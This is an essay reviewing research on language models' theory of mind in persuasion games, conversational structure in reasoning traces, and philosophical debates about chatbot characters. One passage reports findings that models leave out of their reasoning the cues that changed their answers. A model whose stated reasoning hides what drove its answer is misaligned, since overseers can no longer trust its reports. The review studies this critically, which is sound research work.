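Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds, in which beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and that o3 relies on learned associations. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that persuasion doesn't require planning with theory of mind. To win 65% of revealed games, o3 had to choose disclosures that would change the decision of a bot with particular values and gaps in its knowledge. Moore and colleagues reply that matching the bot's preferences to favourable facts could be enough. Even so, o3's clearest failure in the hidden version was not finding out what it needed to know. Models that recommended holidays before asking about the customer's tastes made much the same mistake.

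The human results also complicate this reading. People did no better when they could see what the bot knew and wanted, although this should have helped anyone trying to model it. The game may have been too demanding, since players had to track up to 17 pieces of information. Individual results ranged from winning every game to winning none.

The bot also breaks the ordinary rules of conversation by volunteering no information, and a model trained mostly on cooperative talk may be badly prepared for that. Moore and colleagues accept that o3's failure could come from this mismatch, or from limits in planning or memory. The hidden version may therefore test the fairly narrow skill of questioning an unhelpful partner. That skill still matters because negotiators often face people who reveal nothing unprompted.

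### Newer models

The follow-up appeared in February 2026 but tested a version of o3 from April 2025. Two other studies suggest that some later models are better at using mental states.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to give others particular beliefs by acting instead of talking. For example, to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't, a model could bring both of them into the room, send Liam out, then move Ava somewhere else. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants, though its results varied more across settings than theirs did.

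The experimenters also turned each task into questions about what the characters believed. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. But the model directs every character, so it already has the information about what each one has seen. The task resembles the revealed version of MindGames, so GPT-5's score doesn't show whether it would ask the right questions in the hidden version.

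*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. In one task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the correct description of a speaker's mental state. In the other, it sees only a profile of the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, and picks which of four continuations fits. For example, the profile might describe a client who wants to drink less, doubts that she can, and trusts her counsellor. All four continuations might be about drinking, so the model couldn't identify the right one by topic alone.

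GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% at identifying mental states, but only 15% to 17% at picking the continuation, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the 14 models showed a similar gap. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with 98% to 99% on mental states and 80% to 87% on continuations.

Scores far below 25% suggest that something about the wrong options led the models to pick them. GPT-4o wrote those options to resemble the right one, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they may contain traces of its style. When they replaced the wrong options with unrelated continuations, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%. The human comparison is also limited, since only two specialists tried the forecasting task, on 20 items. They scored 100% and 80%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the same items.

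Most models did badly on this test, although o1-preview and o3 did well at MindGames once they knew the target's mental state. A persuader in MindGames can find the right disclosures by adding up points, but this method doesn't work for predicting what an anxious client will say next. Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that at least one later model can often make such predictions. But models taking this test don't ask questions or choose their own remarks, so a high score doesn't show that a model would find out what a silent partner wants before trying to persuade them.

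## Reasoning traces that read as a conversation

A reasoning model's trace often reads like several people arguing, with objections, questions followed by answers, and sometimes the word "we". This happens even when the model is working on a chemistry problem and, unlike a persuader, has no one's reaction to imagine.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that this is part of what makes such models good at reasoning. They hypothesize that when developers reward a model for correct answers, it learns to simulate exchanges between differing perspectives because those exchanges help it find the answers. The idea draws on research about people. Groups with varied views often solve problems better than individuals, and the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others.

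### What counts as a conversation

One problem in the study is to count the distinct kinds of hydrogen atom in the final product of a four-step chemical synthesis. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace first mentions a similar reaction that starts from a relative of benzene. An objection follows: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene."

Kim and colleagues used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to label the traces. Gemini labeled this passage a perspective shift, meaning a move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach. It also labeled the passage a conflict of perspectives, meaning a disagreement with another perspective or a correction of it. Elsewhere in the trace, DeepSeek-R1 writes that there is a better way to describe the same compound, and Gemini labeled that a shift but not a conflict. The other two labels were question-answering, for a question followed by its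 answer, and reconciliation, for combining conflicting views.

Gemini also divided the trace among five speakers, including a planner, an expert who remembers similar reactions, and a very disagreeable verifier. DeepSeek-V3, a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, wrote a trace with one speaker and no conflicts. It settled on eight as "a reasonable estimate", but that answer was wrong.

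### The comparison across 8,262 problems

Kim and colleagues collected traces on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with instruction-tuned models built from the same base models. They counted a trace as showing a behaviour if Gemini found that behaviour in it more than once. They matched traces by problem and adjusted statistically for length, since a longer trace has more room for questions and objections. The table gives the increase in the share of traces showing each behaviour, in percentage points.

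| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | not reported | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The instruction-tuned models rarely showed these behaviours at any size from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, so model size doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 showed them more often on harder problems.

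The labels seem fairly reliable as descriptions of the text. Gemini's counts correlated with a human rater's at 0.63 for question-answering and 0.86 for conflict. It is less clear that the traces contain different speakers. To test whether Gemini could tell speakers apart, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often Gemini identifies several speakers in text written by one person. Private notes by a mathematician who keeps changing her mind would have been a useful comparison.

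The chemistry trace gives some reason for doubt. Gemini counted three perspective shifts and five conflicts in a passage it assigned to a single speaker, so by its own labels, a conflict of perspectives doesn't require two speakers. It also counted the remark about benzene as backtracking, which means abandoning one approach and trying another. Backtracking is a problem-solving strategy that a person can use alone. When the same sentence is counted as both conflict and backtracking, the two counts will rise and fall together, and their correlation can't show that conversation leads to better strategies.

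### Strengthening a conversational feature

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation affects accuracy by changing the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into separate features. One of the 32,768 features becomes active on words such as "Oh!" and seems to mark surprise or realisation. About 66% of this feature's activations in sampled text were in conversations.

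The experimenters added this feature to the model's activity at every step while it solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Adding the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Adding it also made all four conversational behaviours more frequent, even after adjustment for trace length.

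In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the added feature, it used 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which it had not been given, and got the answer wrong. With the feature, it tried and rejected many combinations, often introducing them with "Wait" or "Another idea", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

The experiment shows that the feature affects accuracy, but many things changed at once. With the feature added, the model checked its results against the target about six more times per trace, while conflicts rose by about one per trace. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a favourable review on the forum LessWrong, points out that conversation and better reasoning could both result from some other internal process. For example, the feature might make the model less willing to stop. It would then write more remarks like "wait" and, by trying more combinations,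 solve more puzzles. Kim and colleagues adjusted their counts of behaviours for trace length, but not their accuracy figures.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the ways the feature could affect accuracy. About 22% of the effect went through checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. They interpret the rest as a direct benefit of exploring more widely. But the rest includes every route the statistical model left out, so it is weak evidence for an effect of conversation in particular.

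They did test whether any disturbance would have helped as much. They took 300 random features associated with conversation and 300 that were not, and tried each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features improved accuracy by about four percentage points more than the others, which is much less than the gain from the surprise feature. Some of the four points may come from influencing how the model starts its sentences, because only the conversational features had to be active near the beginnings of sentences.

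### Rewarding only the answer

Another experiment tested whether conversation develops without anyone asking for it. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no instruction tuning, on Countdown puzzles by reinforcement learning. Its reward was

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and format is 1 if the model put its reasoning and answer in the required places. Nothing in the reward depended on conversation.

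Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Question-answering and conflict became more common throughout. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly changed. At step 40, the model listed combinations mechanically. By step 120, it was writing remarks such as "Again no luck" and suggesting that "we" try negative numbers. Gemini identified two speakers in its reasoning at that point.

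This result fits the hypothesis, since training for accuracy alone increased the behaviours. However, trial and error works well in Countdown, and a single person working through failed attempts might also write "again no luck". The word "we" isn't strong evidence of a second speaker either, because mathematicians routinely use it when writing alone.

The best evidence comes from training the model on dialogues before reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues generated 600 dialogues in which two, three or four invented characters solve Countdown puzzles together, and 600 monologues that reach correct answers to the same puzzles. They trained one copy of the model to write the dialogues and another to write the monologues, then put both through the same reinforcement learning.

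After 40 steps, the dialogue model solved about 38% of puzzles and the monologue model 28%. The model with no such preparation solved 6%, according to the LessWrong review. With Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue model reached 40% by step 150, while the monologue model stayed at around 18%. The two Qwen models ended up with nearly the same accuracy, so it is uncertain whether dialogue raises a model's final accuracy or only helps the model reach it sooner.

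This experiment counters the objection that conversation is just a by-product of learning to reason, because the researchers introduced conversation first and learning then went faster. It also rules out differences in the puzzles or answers as the explanation. But the texts may have differed in more than the number of speakers. Kim and colleagues describe characters who question and correct one another. In their sample dialogue one character stops to recalculate, while the sample monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it. The dialogue model may have benefited from mistakes and corrections in its training text, which a monologue could also contain. A fairer comparison would be to rewrite each dialogue as one person's thoughts, keeping every mistake and correction.

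Training on Countdown dialogues also helped a model learn faster on an unrelated task, telling true political headlines from false ones. The baseline model here had seen neither dialogues nor monologues, so any worked examples of reasoning might have given the same benefit.

### What the trace reveals about the computation

Even if dialogue helps, a trace need not describe the process that produces the answer. Hase and Potts found that models can omit from their reasoning the cues that changed their answers. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that when several copies of a model debate, they can keep the right answer while their reasons drift away from the evidence and towards whatever the group agrees on. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the preceding argument produced it.

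A trace has some influence on what follows, because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. The words "that can't be right" can make a new attempt more likely even if nothing inside the network resembles a disagreement between two people. Kim and colleagues' tests don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the activity behind them. One way to separate them would be to edit an objection out of a trace, leave the internal activity alone, and let the model continue.

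Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for the voices in a model's internal activity. Their eight personas are problem-solving roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, rather than personalities, so this is a related test and not a replication. For each role, they had a model write responses when told to adopt it and when told to avoid it. They took the difference in average internal activity between the two sets of responses as the direction for that role. They then measured how strongly the model's activity pointed in each direction as it answered exam questions.

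A separate language model labelled each paragraph of the reasoning with one role. Herrmann and colleagues ranked the eight roles by the strength of the matching activity and scored the ranking 1 if the labelled role came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. A random ranking averages 0.34. They also ranked the roles by how common their labels were, ignoring the activity. In another test, they strengthened or weakened particular roles in particular paragraphs, chosen because those roles had predicted right or wrong answers.

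| Model | Score, ranking by how common the label is | Score, ranking by activity | Accuracy before changes | Accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

Activity did better than label frequency in only two of the four models, and not by much. At best, the role directions were barely better than random directions at predicting whether an answer would be correct. The eight roles also overlapped, since their directions amounted to only about two to four independent ones. Changing the roles improved three models slightly and made Phi-4 much worse.

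Herrmann and colleagues note that a paragraph can involve exploring, solving and checking at once, so giving each paragraph a single label may hide some of the agreement. Their method could also miss voices that don't fit these eight roles. Still, these results give little support to the claim that the speakers in a trace match separate processes in the network. How to interpret chains of thought more broadly is also an open question. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises it even though an OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May.

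Kim and colleagues don't say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked a similar question about the characters that language models play in conversation with users.

### Role-play without a fixed role

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. A language model predicts how a text is likely to continue. If the text begins by introducing a helpful assistant and a user, a likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next. The model has learned from novels, film scripts and interviews, so it can also write lines for many other characters. If a user steers the conversation towards a love triangle, the chatbot may play the rejected lover.

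This description lets people talk about a character's beliefs and desires without attributing them to the model. Suppose a model whose training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say that the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, who would sincerely give that answer.

The comparison with an actor fails in one respect, because an actor usually knows who the character is before going on stage, while a chatbot has a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot claims to have thought of an animal, and its answers so far fit a fox, a cat and a rabbit. It names the fox. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name the cat, which also fits the earlier answers. A player who had chosen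 an animal at the start would name the same one both times, but the chatbot had only a range of animals consistent with the text.

Shanahan and colleagues mention that the chatbot could commit to an animal by writing it in an internal monologue that the user doesn't see. Reasoning models can now do this in their reasoning traces. If a model writes "fox" in its trace and can still read the trace when it answers, the choice of animal no longer depends on the final reply.

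The role-play account extends easily to voices within a trace. A model that can continue a scene between a detective and a sceptical colleague can also continue a passage in which one voice proposes a solution and another finds the mistake. It might learn to do so more often if this led to rewards. But the 2023 paper is mainly about models before reinforcement learning. It explains why a model can produce these voices, but not why it would use them when solving a puzzle, or whether they help.

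### Do the characters have minds?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the companion or assistant people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his main argument. Each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and the steps may happen in different data centres, with one reply from Vancouver and the next from Virginia. Nothing persists between them except a record of the conversation. Birch compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Even if each doctor passes a full transcript to the next, the patient hasn't seen the same doctor throughout.

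Keeling and Street reply that the doctors differ in ways that two running copies of a language model do not. The copies have the same weights and would process the same transcript in the same way. If the second doctor had all the first one's memories and dispositions, the patient might well accept that the two were psychologically continuous. Keeling and Street admit that this reply doesn't cover every case, since a company may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one.

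Keeling and Street's main argument is that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons & Dragons, with Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Each keeps track of what both characters want and believe. Roberta can surprise Callum, but he would object if the queen became gentle for no reason. The players therefore simulate the queen together. If Roberta left and a language model took over with a transcript of the game, the queen could continue with the same aims and grudges. Keeling and Street think users and language models jointly simulate a chatbot's character in the same way, so it doesn't matter which data centre produces the next reply.

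They go further and claim that such characters have beliefs, desires and intentions, relying on Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. In the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation on a grid, a "glider" is a group of cells that seems to travel across the board. Tracking gliders makes the board far easier to predict than tracking every cell, and on Dennett's view this makes the glider real. Similarly, Callum can predict the game much better from the queen's desire for order at court than from Roberta's brain cells, or from Roberta's own personality if she is kind. Keeling and Street take no position on whether characters are conscious.

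They distinguish these characters from Frodo in a finished novel and from Wilson, the volleyball a castaway befriends in *Cast Away*, because a chatbot's character can refuse a request or take a story somewhere the user didn't expect. A reader can predict Frodo's behaviour from his desires, but the book can't respond to anything new, and Wilson's replies come entirely from the castaway.

This answers the point about data centres well, but it is less convincing as an argument that characters have minds. Birch could agree that talking about a character's desires helps with prediction and still deny that the desires exist. Keeling and Street acknowledge that their case depends on a view like Dennett's, which they don't defend. The twenty-questions game also limits the continuity they can claim. A belief in the transcript can pass from one reply to the next, but the chatbot's secret animal did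 not. Callum, by contrast, could give the bard a secret and keep it all evening without telling anyone.

### Several voices from one source

People also imagine characters who seem to act on their own. *Explaining the Illusion of Independent Agency in Imagined Persons* (Davies, 2022) describes a child whose trip to a horse show went badly because her imaginary friend had other plans. In surveys, between 61% and 92% of authors said that some of their characters had become independent, on average after about 30,000 words.

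Davies attributes a character's apparent independence to the author's practice. Someone learning to type has to think about each finger, but an experienced typist thinks about the sentence and the fingers seem to move by themselves. Likewise, an author at first works out deliberately what a character would do. With enough practice this becomes automatic, and the author notices only the result, which can be surprising. In Davies's view, the independence is an illusion because the author's mind still produces everything the character does.

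The theory fits the finding that major characters become independent but minor ones rarely do. It explains dreams less well, because even a barely known acquaintance acts independently in them. Davies suggests that the dreamer fills in such people from stock characters, but he has no direct evidence for this.

His account weakens one of Keeling and Street's contrasts. They say Wilson can't surprise the castaway with a belief the castaway didn't give him. But if an imaginary friend can disappoint the child who invented it, Wilson might also surprise a castaway who has had enough practice imagining him. Surprise alone therefore doesn't show that a character comes from outside the person imagining it, let alone that it has a mind of its own.

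A reasoning trace is more like the author's case than the Dungeons & Dragons game, because one model writes every voice. A critical verifier's objections come from the same network as the proposals it criticises, even if the verifier seems independent to a reader. The explanation in terms of practice doesn't carry over directly, because it depends on a division between what a person does consciously and what becomes automatic. The study by Kim and colleagues doesn't show that a language model has such a division.

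Keeling and Street's argument about joint simulation concerns only characters in conversation with a user. While a model is writing a trace, nobody else is there to keep the verifier in character. Birch's point about separate data centres is also mainly about conversations, but a stricter version would apply to traces too, because it holds that continuity breaks whenever the network runs again to produce another word.

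Keeling and Street allow that Frodo may have met their conditions while Tolkien was writing, when Tolkien's imagination could still respond to what the other characters did. By the same argument from real patterns, a voice in an unfinished trace might also meet them, even without a user, provided that treating it as a separate character improves predictions.

Researchers could test this by giving a predictor the first half of a trace and having it forecast the next passage, once with a description of several speakers and once with a description of a single reasoner who often checks their own work. If both descriptions led to equally good forecasts, there would be no reason, even on Dennett's view, to count the speakers as separate minds.
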